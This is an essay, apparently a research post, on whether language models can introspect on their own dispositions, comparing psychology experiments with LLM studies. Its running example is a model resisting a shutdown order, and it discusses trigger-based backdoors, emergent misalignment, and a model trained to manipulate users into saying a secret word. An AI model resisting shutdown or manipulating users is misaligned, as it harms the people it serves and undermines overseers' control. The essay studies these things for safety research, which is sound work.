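In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argues that people learn their own dispositions in much the same way as they learn other people's. A teacher finds out that a pupil is lazy by following his work, noticing his excuses and comparing him with others. The method hardly changes when the teacher asks whether he himself is lazy. He knows more of his own excuses, including the unspoken ones, but finds it harder to be neutral.

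On this account, people reach general statements about themselves, such as "I am more easily irritated than most", by induction from what they have done and felt. Ryle thinks, for example, that twenty varied sums are enough to show that a boy can do long division, and that conclusion covers sums he has never tried. So on this account people can also know how they would act in new conditions, provided that these resemble old ones.

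People have much less evidence about what they would do when the condition is unlike anything that has happened before. To find out whether someone is really devoted to a cause, Ryle says, we would want to see how he acted if it required half his fortune or his life. Often nobody can arrange this, and on Ryle's view the devotee cannot find out by looking inward instead. Staged tests of someone's inclinations can also mislead, because a conceited person who recognises the test may behave modestly out of conceit.

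Ryle does allow for a kind of self-knowledge that needs no induction. Someone whistling a tune is ready for the next bar and, if interrupted, can say how they would have gone on. They know about something that did not happen, but only as part of a task already under way. Lindsey's prefilling experiment found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1, which compared a word inserted into its response with a record of what it had been about to say.

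### Looking at the world and making up one's mind

Gareth Evans described a different method in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks whether I believe it will rain tomorrow, I think about the weather rather than examine my mind, and if I conclude that it will rain, I say that I believe it will. Philosophers call this the *transparency method*, because I look through the question about my belief to the question of what is true. The method works even for questions I have never considered, as long as the judgement I reach is properly connected to what I say about myself.

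Suppose I use the method to work out whether I would refuse to answer an insulting question in a job interview. I think about the interview and conclude that refusing is the right response. That conclusion is a good guide to what I would do only if my behaviour in the interview would follow the judgement I make now, and the method does not establish whether it would.

Richard Moran, who develops the idea of transparency in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), distinguishes deciding what one will do from predicting it. A person who is asked whether they are coming to dinner on Friday usually answers by deciding. A friend who knows how often they cancel can only predict whether they will come. The person's answer has a special authority because their decision helps make it true.

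People can also decide what they would do in situations that have never arisen, for instance by resolving to refuse any bribe. But the decision partly creates the disposition the person then reports, so the report is no evidence that they were already disposed to refuse bribes. Deciding also works only for behaviour that a decision can control when the time comes, and no one can decide whether they will panic in a fire.

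Schwitzgebel accepts the transparency method for fairly trivial attitudes, such as preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate, which affect little besides what one orders. He thinks it fails for the attitudes that matter most to a person's character. He imagines Ralph, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that women and men are equally intelligent. But women in Ralph's classes rarely seem bright to him, and a good comment from a woman surprises him more than the same comment from a man. If Ralph uses the method and asks himself whether women are as intelligent as men, he will answer yes. His surprise in class is also part of his attitude, but asking the question doesn't reveal it.

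Ralph's colleagues may know this about him better than he does, if they have seen enough of his behaviour. But other people's opinions can mislead too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother, and Kate believes it, although she in fact trusts her mother. And if Ralph had never taught women or sat on a hiring committee, neither he nor his colleagues would have had any relevant behaviour to judge from, and his sincere statement would have been almost the only evidence.

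Professors do not seem to know even some of the dispositions they exercise most often. In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 66% of the philosophy professors who responded said they answered at least 98% of student emails, a figure they could have checked in their sent mail. The researchers then sent the respondents emails made to look like they came from undergraduates. The professors who had claimed at least 98% answered 64% of them, and those who had given lower estimates answered 57%. Across all respondents, the estimates explained 1.1% of the variation in who replied.

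### The reasons behind a choice

The best-known experiments on the limits of introspection concern why people did something, rather than what they would do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

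These shoppers knew which pair they had judged best but denied a tendency that had apparently just affected that judgement. Nisbett and Wilson explain such results by distinguishing the *content* of the mind from its *processes*. People know their current sensations, what they are attending to and many facts about their past, and they know more than observers do about their emotions and plans. But they have little or no direct access to the processes that lead from a stimulus to a response. When asked for a reason, they offer a plausible cause, which is sometimes the real one.

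Another of their experiments supports this explanation more directly. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the extract more moving. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have nearly the same influence. Reading the description gave the first group no advantage in judging its effect, which suggests that both groups were drawing on a common theory of what moves readers.

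Nisbett and Wilson propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the stimulus and the response. Song and colleagues set a similar requirement for language models, which is privileged access.

Researchers still dispute whether the stocking experiment discredits introspection. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that researchers have mistaken the causes of a mental process for the process itself, so a shopper could introspect on a decision without knowing what caused it. This may show that people can introspect on their decisions, but it doesn't show that they can introspect on their dispositions. A disposition links a condition to a response, and someone who can't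 tell which conditions influence their decisions doesn't know that link.

### An interview imagined and an interview endured

People can be very wrong about how they would react to an unpleasant situation they haven't faced before. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a 32-year-old man asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. They told the women to write how they thought they would react, not how they thought they should. They then had 25 other women answer these questions in a face-to-face interview, which the women believed was for a research assistant job, and filmed them with a hidden camera.

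| Response | Imagined (197 women) | Actual (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Leave the interview | 16% | 0% |
| Report the interviewer | 6% | 0% |
| Answer and take no stand | 32% | 52% |

Some of the women who were actually harassed politely asked why the interviewer wanted to know, but four-fifths of those who asked waited until the end, when he invited questions.

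The women's predictions were wrong as a whole. If 68% of them would really refuse to answer, a group of 25 would almost never all answer, as the women in the other study did. Because different women took part in the two studies, the figures cannot show that any particular woman mispredicted herself.

Woodzicka and LaFrance attribute the error to emotion. Of the women who imagined the interview, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid. Of the women who were actually interviewed, 16% reported anger and 40% reported at least some fear. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the women in the real interview rated their feelings on a list of moods. But they reported more fear than 25 women in a control interview, who were asked equally surprising questions that were not sexual, such as whether people found them morbid. Among the harassed women, those who were more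 afraid were less likely to confront the interviewer (r = −0.40), while anger had no detectable association with confronting him. In the imagined interviews, women who expected to feel angry were more likely to say they would confront him.

So the women seem to have based their predictions on an emotion that the real questions mostly did not produce. They could have been entirely right about how they felt while reading the scenario, and about what someone who felt that way would do. But they were not yet in the state that the trigger condition would cause, and introspection could not put them in it in advance.

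### Generosity

People sometimes predict that they will behave better than they do. Epley and Dunning (2000) studied people's belief that they are kinder than their peers in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, and Dunning (2013) summarises the results in *The paradox of knowing*. Before a charity drive, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and they expected 56% of their peers to do so, but only 43% bought one. In a laboratory game where each player could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% said that they would cooperate, and they expected 64% of others to do so, but only 61% cooperated.

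The students therefore judged other people much more accurately than themselves. Dunning argues that people see how circumstances constrain others but think their own behaviour follows from their intentions. In another experiment, students rated their own chance of helping someone who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They predicted that 72% of other students would help when alone and 50% in a group. When the situation was real, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students overestimated everyone's helpfulness, but they predicted the effect of being in a group quite well for others, though not for themselves.

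Self-predictions may contain information even when they are too high overall. In a voting study, people's predictions about themselves correlated (r = 0.51) with whether they voted. Strangers predicted nearly as well (r = 0.48) from five pieces of information that each person had provided, including how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won. People's reports of their present attitudes were evidently useful for predicting their behaviour, even to a stranger.

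Other people do not always know best what someone would do. Woodzicka and LaFrance recall that when the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people how most others would respond to orders to inflict harm, they expected a majority to disobey, but the majority obeyed. People have learned roughly how others behave in elections and charity drives, perhaps because these events are familiar, but few have watched anyone receive an order like Milgram's.

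Vanity does not fully explain why people mispredict their own behavior. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) report seven studies with more than 2,000 participants on a morally neutral question. Some people examined a stimulus piece by piece and stopped once they had made up their minds. Others saw a sample, so that they knew exactly what to imagine, and predicted how many pieces they would need. People needed fewer pieces than predicted, although they had little reason to be proud of needing more evidence.

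Dunning adds that people do have privileged insight into their private doubts and anxieties. Many students, for example, have reservations about heavy drinking, don't realise that others share them, and go along with the crowd. They know they are reluctant, but their reluctance doesn't determine what they do.

### When people predict themselves well

All these experiments look for errors, but people often predict their own behavior correctly in everyday life. People who say they will be at work tomorrow usually are. Schwitzgebel claims to know that he is good at Scrabble and prefers business news to celebrity gossip. For talkativeness, which is easy to observe and not especially good or bad, people's self-ratings agree moderately with how much they talk.

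These successes mostly depend on a record or an intention. Scrabble scores are a record, and anyone who has seen them can make the same prediction. An intention is better evidence that introspection can help, because other people may not know about it until the person tells them. The intention is also part of what disposes the person to act, so someone who can report it knows something about the disposition through introspection. Psychologists have found that people who predict a behaviour tend to carry it out afterwards, which suggests that predicting is sometimes a way of forming an intention.

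But intentions can also lead people to overlook their past behavior. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take but do not underestimate other people's. When predicting their own times, people imagine carrying out the plan and give too little weight to how long similar tasks took before. Helzer and Dunning (2012), in *Why and When Peer Prediction Is Superior to Self-Prediction*, similarly found that people give more weight to aspirations when predicting their own performance and to past achievement when predicting other people's.

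An intention is therefore a good guide to what a person will do if they will remember it, can carry it out, and will still have much the same motives when the time comes. The intention to go to work tomorrow meets these conditions. Fear would probably have changed the motives of the women who imagined confronting the interviewer.

### What carries over to language models

Ryle's method depends on remembering some of one's own past actions. A language model ordinarily begins a conversation with no memory of any other. Training has shaped its weights, but it can review what it did last week only if someone gives it the transcripts, which anyone else could read too. It may also have learned in training what people write about language models, which puts it in something like Kate's position with her therapist.

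Deciding also works differently for a language model than for a person. A person who resolves to refuse bribes still has that resolution when someone later offers one. If a model decides in one conversation that it would comply with a shutdown order, the decision does not change its weights, so it can guide the model only while it remains in the text the model is reading. A copy that receives the order in another conversation has no access to the decision, so the model's answer about what it would do there can only be a prediction.

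The women's error required only that the real interview produce a state that the imagined one did not, and that this state affect behaviour. A language model could in principle make the same error without having a body. Ferrara's experiments show that an active internal state can change a model's choices without the model reporting it. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a real shutdown order produces a state that a question about shutdown does not. The gap between imagined and real situations could be smaller for models than for people, since a description and a real order may both reach the model as text, and the two texts can be nearly the same.

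Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is the easiest to apply to language models. A model trained on human writing has learned many theories about why people and machines behave as they do. It can use these theories to give a plausible account of itself without drawing on any information specific to itself, so Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an informed observer is at least as necessary for models as for people.

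Woodzicka and LaFrance had to compare one group's predictions with another group's behaviour. With a language model, researchers can ask what it would do and then give the actual situation to a copy with the same weights that has not been asked the question. They can repeat this hundreds of times without the prediction influencing the behaviour.

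## By what routes could a model's report reach a disposition?

Claude Opus 4.1 can sometimes report a concept that an experimenter has added to its activations. The same ability could tell it how it would respond to a real shutdown order only if that disposition affects its activations when someone asks about it. If the activations would be the same whether the model was disposed to comply or to resist, reading them could not reveal which it would do.

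Even with that premise, the conclusion follows only if the model can also detect this particular activity and connect it with the right behaviour. Ferrara's steered models almost never reported the state that changed their choices. In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Shiller adds that each kind of internal state might need its own detection mechanism. For example, someone could probably train a model to count the token positions where its residual stream repeats the previous one, but Shiller sees no reason to expect that model to do well at other introspective tasks.

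### Two models with opposite dispositions

An invented example shows how the missing premise can be false. Models A and B are identical except for one weight. Both contain a hidden unit whose activity g depends on t, the strength of the internal signal that a shutdown order has arrived:

g = max(0, t − 0.5)

The unit outputs zero until t exceeds 0.5, and a real order gives t = 1. Its output is g multiplied by a weight, which is +2 in model A and −2 in model B. Positive output makes the model comply and negative output makes it resist.

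| What the model is reading | t | g | Output in A | Output in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question that does not evoke a shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A faint description of a shutdown | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A vivid description | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| A real order | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

When t = 0, the unit's activation is zero, so its output weight has no effect. A and B then have identical activations and give the same report. If both say they would comply, A is right and B is wrong, but A has no more self-knowledge than B. A researcher who tested only A could easily mistake its correct report for self-knowledge.

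The faint description makes no difference, because t is still below 0.5. The vivid one produces outputs of +0.6 and −0.6, so the models' answers can now differ. Even then, g is 0.3 in both models, and the difference appears only in what the unit passes on to the rest of the network.

So even a perfect ability to read activations can't distinguish A from B unless the disposition leaves a trace when its trigger is absent or the question leads the model to simulate the shutdown adequately. Even a vivid description may not produce an adequate simulation. Suppose that A has another unit, with activity max(0, t − 0.9) and an output weight of −20. At t = 0.8 this unit is inactive, the total output is still +0.6, and A predicts that it will comply. At t = 1 the unit contributes −2, the total is −1, and A resists. A could correctly report everything that was active while it considered the description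 and still mispredict its behaviour, like the women who imagined a harassing interview without the fear that the real one caused.

### Standing traces

Suppose the training that made A compliant also shifted its activations slightly on every text. This shift would be a *standing trace*, and A could in principle detect it without reading anything about shutdown. Fine-tuning can leave such traces. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that adapters trained on narrow tasks added nearly the same direction to a model's activations even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single steering vector can reproduce a fine-tuned model's descriptions of its tendencies.

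A report based on a standing trace is grounded if the trace is part of what produces the behaviour. If the trace is only a by-product of the same training, later training could remove the behaviour but leave the trace, and the model would keep giving the old report. Researchers can check this by weakening the trace and seeing whether both the behaviour and the report change.

A standing trace is accessible to people who can read the model's activations, but not to people who see only its text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of this kind by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model has no copy of the original to compare itself with, so an outsider who has both models may be better placed to find the trace.

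### Simulation

A model can also predict its behaviour by processing a description of the situation and using its response as the prediction. In Shiller's example, someone asked how they would answer "Was Lincoln the 14th president?" only has to consider whether he was, and doesn't need to examine their beliefs. Likewise, a model asked whether it would comply with an order may just respond to the description of the order and give that response as its prediction.

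Simulation is grounded when processing the description uses the same weights that would produce the behaviour. In the invented example, changing A's output weight from +2 to −2 would change its answer to the vivid description but not to the faint one. The question itself can also interfere. *Don't Ask* (2026) warns that asking a model to rate its state can disturb that state. Similarly, a question about shutdown might make the model respond as someone answering a question rather than as an agent that has just received an order.

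Someone with a copy of the model can give it the same description and run the same simulation, so the simulation is not private from them. This holds even if their computer is slower or costs more to run, because Song and colleagues compare only the amount of computation. Someone who has only examples of the model's past answers cannot run the simulation and may predict its answers less well. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation can give a model privileged access, but they do not accept that it meets their second-order requirement.

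If a model is simulating, its predictions should improve as the description includes more of what matters in the real situation. They should also change when the disposition changes, even if nothing in training described that change. The model should make errors mainly where the real situation has effects that the description lacks. Researchers could also interfere with the model's processing of the description, which should spoil a simulated prediction but not a memorised one.

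### Learned self-descriptions

Training may have taught a model to say that it complies with shutdown orders. Its developer may have trained it on documents about itself, or fine-tuning that changed its behaviour may also have stored a description of the new behaviour. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, point out that this second possibility makes many experiments hard to interpret. In *causal bypassing*, an intervention creates a disposition and also causes an accurate report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the disposition. For example, fine-tuning might make a model risk-seeking and also give it the stored belief "I am risk-seeking". The model would then keep reporting that it was risk-seeking even if it stopped seeking risks.

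A report of this kind is not grounded, although it may be accurate while the behaviour still matches the stored description. Morris and Plunkett add that training cannot store a description for every situation. A model that has learned the sentence "I comply with shutdown orders" may therefore be right about ordinary cases but wrong about an order that arrives halfway through a week's work.

If a model's description of its disposition comes from documents about the model, an outsider who has read them can give the same description, so the route is not private. If the description is instead a by-product of fine-tuning and appears nowhere in the data, an outsider would have to infer it from the training examples or the model's behaviour.

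To detect a learned self-description, researchers would have to change the disposition without changing the self-description. In the invented example, they would change A's output weight from +2 to −2 and ask again with a vivid description. The answer would change only if the model was simulating it rather than repeating a learned one. This is difficult in a real model because more fine-tuning could change the self-description along with the disposition.

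Shiller suggests a possibility between a standing trace and a learned description: a single representation, such as "the assistant likes risks", may produce both a model's choices and its descriptions of itself. A model writing lines for Spider-Man could use the same knowledge of the character to say that he values justice and to have him reject an offer from the Green Goblin. Shiller doesn't consider this introspection, since the model never examines itself. The report could still be grounded, because changing the representation would change both the choices and the description. Morris and Plunkett's model would call itself risk-seeking just as correctly, but its report is ungrounded because it stores its description separately from whatever makes it take risks.

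Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to distinguish such cases by looking inside the model. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines based on randomly generated preferences about noise, price and other features. The training data never stated these preferences. In separate conversations, they asked the model how much weight it gave each feature.

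The model learned to follow the intended preferences in its choices before it could report its preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but at only about 0.25 with the ones it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report.

Atkinson and colleagues then added small adapters to these two versions of the model, in 32 matched pairs, and trained both adapters in each pair to choose for the same new character. All the models chose well, but only those built on the later version reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean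 identical patterns. They also switched on only the parts that contributed most to one task and had the model do the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

This is good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices shared a mechanism. It does not show whether the model used a standing trace or a simulation, because each request for a report also described a pair of products, and the model could have simulated the choice between them. The two groups' scores also overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences correctly through a mechanism largely unrelated to its choices.

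### Inference from general knowledge or observed behaviour

A model may know that companies train chatbots to follow their operators' instructions and conclude that it would comply with a shutdown order. This inference is not grounded in the model's own disposition, since another model with the same knowledge would draw the same conclusion. Morris and Plunkett compare it to reading in a psychology book that people generally use a certain mental shortcut and correctly guessing that you are using it too.

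If the model can read transcripts of its own behaviour, it can make a better inference. The disposition caused the behaviour and the behaviour affects the report, so the report is grounded. But the report fails Lindsey's internality criterion, and neither kind of inference is private.

Researchers can test for inference by giving the same information to a different model and seeing whether it predicts the first model's behaviour equally well. They can also give the first model a false transcript. If it describes the behaviour in that transcript as its own tendency, it relied at least partly on what it read.

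A single answer may combine several routes. For instance, a model might simulate a shutdown and reach one answer, then give the opposite answer it learned in training. These tests can therefore show that a route contributes to an answer without showing that it is the only one.

### How closely real models resemble the example

One could object that A and B are too artificial, because a model's weights shape all its activations and training rarely changes just one weight. Two real models with opposite dispositions would almost certainly differ somewhere in their activity, even while answering an unrelated question.

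This is true, but the model can't necessarily use a difference in activity. Suppose the hidden unit leaks slightly, so that g is 0.01 when t = 0. Its output is then +0.02 in A and −0.02 in B. To report its disposition from this trace, a model would need other weights that turn +0.02 into "I would comply" and −0.02 into "I would resist", without confusing the trace with those of its many other dispositions. Shiller doubts that ordinary training does much to encourage such abilities. Models learn largely by predicting text that people or other systems wrote, and reading their own activations is not obviously useful for that.

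The objection is stronger when it concerns the gate, the threshold that keeps the unit silent. Many current models use smooth functions instead of max(0, x), so a unit's activity is rarely exactly zero. Wang and colleagues also found that a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a trigger, can depend on activity that is always present. They added one fixed vector at the last token of every prompt, and the model took risks when the trigger was present and avoided them otherwise. The vector may change what the model's attention heads respond to, so that they detect the trigger when it appears.

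In that case, a disposition does leave a standing trace when its trigger is absent, although the invented example assumes it doesn't. But the model with this vector was poor at reporting that it had a backdoor. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) similarly notes that the effects behind such self-reports weaken when training limits a behaviour to cases where a trigger is present. The vector may make the model search for the trigger without representing what the model will do when it finds it.

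Another reply is that a good description of a situation can open the gate, because reading about the situation may activate much of what the situation itself would. One of Lindsey's experiments gives this some support. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how strongly they represented that word. All the models represented it more strongly than other unrelated words, and most did so even when told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it could be active without affecting the output.

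Lindsey's experiment used single words, but a situation contains much more. An agent that receives a shutdown order may be reading pages of unfinished work, error messages and instructions from several people. The question "Would you let us shut you down?" includes none of this. A description long enough to include it all would probably be a better guide to what the agent would do, but its writer would have to know which details matter.

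If this reply is right, it supports simulation, not the original inference from detecting injected concepts. A model that simulates its response well can predict its behaviour even if it can't notice anything odd in its own activations, and a model that is excellent at noticing injected concepts may still simulate badly.

### Why a detector of unusual activity could miss a disposition

Lindsey guesses that models detect injected concepts with an anomaly detector. Such a detector could register every injected vector and still miss a disposition. Suppose it responds to the size of the difference between the model's activity and a baseline for the text, and that a disposition adds a constant trace to the activity. If the detector developed in a model that already had the disposition, the baseline would include the trace, and the disposition would produce no difference. An injected vector is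 not in the baseline, so it would produce a difference as large as the vector itself.

A disposition that fine-tuning has just added might be easier to detect than an older one, because the detector's baseline could still be h₀. Experiments with newly trained adapters might then overstate how aware models are of tendencies they have had since their original training. This would not happen if fine-tuning also adjusted the detector.

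In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training led Gemma to treat a constant disturbance as normal. A vector trained to improve the model's detection was always present, yet the model still answered "no" when the researchers injected nothing else. A model can therefore be sensitive to new disturbances without reporting a permanent one. Because the researchers had trained the vector to produce that answer, the result doesn't show that models cannot notice constant activity.

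A trace can also go undetected because it points in the wrong direction. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with concepts they located badly. The disturbances were fairly similar in size, but those from the well-located concepts were better aligned with what the gate heads respond to. A disposition might leave a large trace that no such component responds to.

A detector might also respond to a disposition without identifying it. When Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen to "Name a word" without any injection, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so its wrong guesses of "apple" after injections may have been a default. A model that detected something unusual while considering a shutdown might likewise default to saying it would comply, the usual answer for an assistant.

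In the invented example, the vivid description produces an output of +0.6 in model A and −0.6 in model B. A detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance would give the same reading in both models, although one is about to report that it would comply and the other that it would resist.

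## Can a model describe a general tendency that training gave it?

Fine-tuning can give a model a tendency that the training data never describes, and researchers can then ask the model about itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented decisions between a riskier option and a safer one. Some models learned to always choose the riskier option and others the safer one, but none of the examples included labels showing which option was riskier. Afterwards, the first group described themselves as risk-seeking and the second as risk-averse. Betley and colleagues call this ability *behavioural self-awareness*.

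Such tests ask the model about its tendency directly. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment, asking the model whether it preferred risk or safety and having it rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. They also told it that they had fine-tuned how it chose between lotteries and asked it to guess in which direction. The model could not see any of its earlier choices, so it could not infer the answer from its behaviour. General knowledge about language models would not have helped much either, since fine-tuning can push the same model towards risk or safety.

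The result is an example of *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model uses information that its training examples imply together but that no single example states. For instance, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and other cities can sometimes work out which real city the label refers to. The model learns this fact from scattered evidence, not by introspection, and it could have learned "I am risk-seeking" the same way.

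### One vector on every token

Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They found that a LoRA adapter on a single layer, at best the 22nd, taught the model to describe its attitude to risk as well as adapters on every layer did. They then recorded the vector that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of the passage about Trafalgar. For each pair of these 40 vectors, they calculated the cosine similarity:

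cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The adapter could have used up to 64 independent directions, but when Wang and colleagues ignored the minus signs, nearly all the similarities were close to 1.

Because these figures leave out the signs, they show only that the vectors lie along one line. The adapter might have pushed in opposite directions for lotteries and naval history. A further experiment removes most of this doubt. Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector, trained on the same choices and added at the last token of every prompt, just before the model answered. Although this vector could not vary with the text, the model described its attitude to risk at least as well as it had with the adapter.

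Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens to find the words closest to the direction the adapter had learned. For a model trained to choose safely, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in other languages, but also "clarinet". They propose that the original model already represents caution and uses this representation in many tasks. Strengthening it is an easy way to get the training examples right, and it also changes what the model says about itself.

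Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small the change could be. They used a rank-1 adapter, in which B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so that the adapter adds

BAx = (a · x) b

to the output of its layer. Whatever the input x, the result is a multiple of b. They trained such adapters to make Gemma 2 9B take risks and to make Qwen2.5 Coder 32B write insecure code. In another task, Gemma 2 27B learned to manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word, "ring" or "spring". The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained tendency.

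| Trained tendency | Rank-32 adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Fixed vector taken from adapter | Fixed vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Eliciting "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Eliciting "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether these vectors share a component that makes a model more aware of itself by training the same Qwen model separately on risk and on insecure code. The vectors for the two tendencies were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. After the insecure-code directions were removed from the risk vectors, the model still answered at least 92% of questions about risk correctly. Using one tendency's vector for questions about the other gave only 10% to 22% correct answers. Fine-tuning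 therefore seems to add a particular tendency rather than a general ability to introspect, though the original model could already have such an ability and apply it to whichever vector is present.

### A disposition that is always active

The risk vector is a standing trace. It is active when someone asks the model whether it prefers risk or safety, even if no lottery is mentioned, and it also makes the model choose riskier options when it is offered a lottery. The disposition is therefore also a present state, and the model does not need to simulate a lottery or detect unusual activity to report it.

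This connects the two kinds of self-knowledge, but only for tendencies that are always active. When risk-taking depended on a trigger, the same method produced poor self-reports.

Even for general tendencies, the experiments may overstate how strong a trace training usually leaves in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that amplifying such traces made a model produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. The paper attributes the traces to overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. A commercial model acquires its caution or agreeableness from far more varied training than a few thousand lotteries, so these tendencies may leave weaker traces. Repeating the risk experiment with mixed data would show whether the self-descriptions weaken along with the trace.

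### Self-knowledge or risky talk?

A less generous explanation of the same results is that a vector representing caution could make both cautious options and cautious words more likely. The model would then answer "safety" for much the same reason that Lindsey's stimulated model would finish "I am thinking about" with "love". It would act and talk cautiously without representing caution as a fact about itself. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, an early report on the project, found that steering affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, and suggested there might be no separate mechanism for awareness.

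Lindsey, by contrast, takes the vector result as a sign of a partly introspective mechanism. On both readings the answer is grounded, but they differ over how the vector produces it. Researchers could test the two readings by asking the steered model about someone else. If the vector merely favours certain words, the model should call a stranger cautious about as readily as itself. Ferrara's strongest pain vector failed a similar test, since it made Llama find pain in other people's neutral writing as often as in itself.

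Betley and colleagues did not claim to have settled the matter. In a passage that Morris and Plunkett quote, they leave open whether the model introspects when asked or whether the same training data separately caused the behaviour and the description. Finding a single vector does not quite exclude separate causes, because one vector can be the sum of two:

v = v(act) + v(say)

The first part might change the model's choices, and the second might change how it describes itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that vectors can affect one without the other. They steered four open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters while the models answered two personality questionnaires and played two gambling games, one that involved turning over cards and another that involved pumping up a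 balloon. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effects of random vectors.

Vectors made from descriptions of people, such as someone who seeks thrills, shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of vector, model and questionnaire, but shifted the choices in none of 40. Vectors made from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues then combined the two kinds of vector with opposite signs. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these mixtures made it report more risk while taking less, or the reverse.

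This counts against the simplest version of the sceptical reading, on which any push towards risk makes a model both talk and act as if it favours risk. It also means a model's description of its attitude to risk can change while its behaviour stays the same. Wang and colleagues' vector may have affected both, even though the training rewarded only choices, because their training scenarios were varied. Kocielnik and colleagues' choice vectors came from particular games and kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may have represented "turn over more cards" rather than risk. A vector that has to work for many decisions is more likely to use the model's general concept of risk, which the model can also put into words. Kocielnik and colleagues themselves suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen a link between choice and description that is weak in the original model.

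If a model's description of a tendency depends on the tendency itself, the description should change again when further training reverses the tendency. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. After each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and had the models rate their own harmfulness, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

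Across 15 versions of the models, the self-ratings rose and fell with the measured harm (rank correlation 0.79). But the second round of training changed the self-ratings more than the behaviour. In the trivia models, average self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harm fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap came from the two smaller models, while the largest mostly recovered. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, whereas a self-rating presumably describes typical behaviour. Even so, anyone relying on the smaller models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

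*Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the untrained ability to describe learned behaviours unreliable, and these results bear that out.

### Reporting numerical preferences

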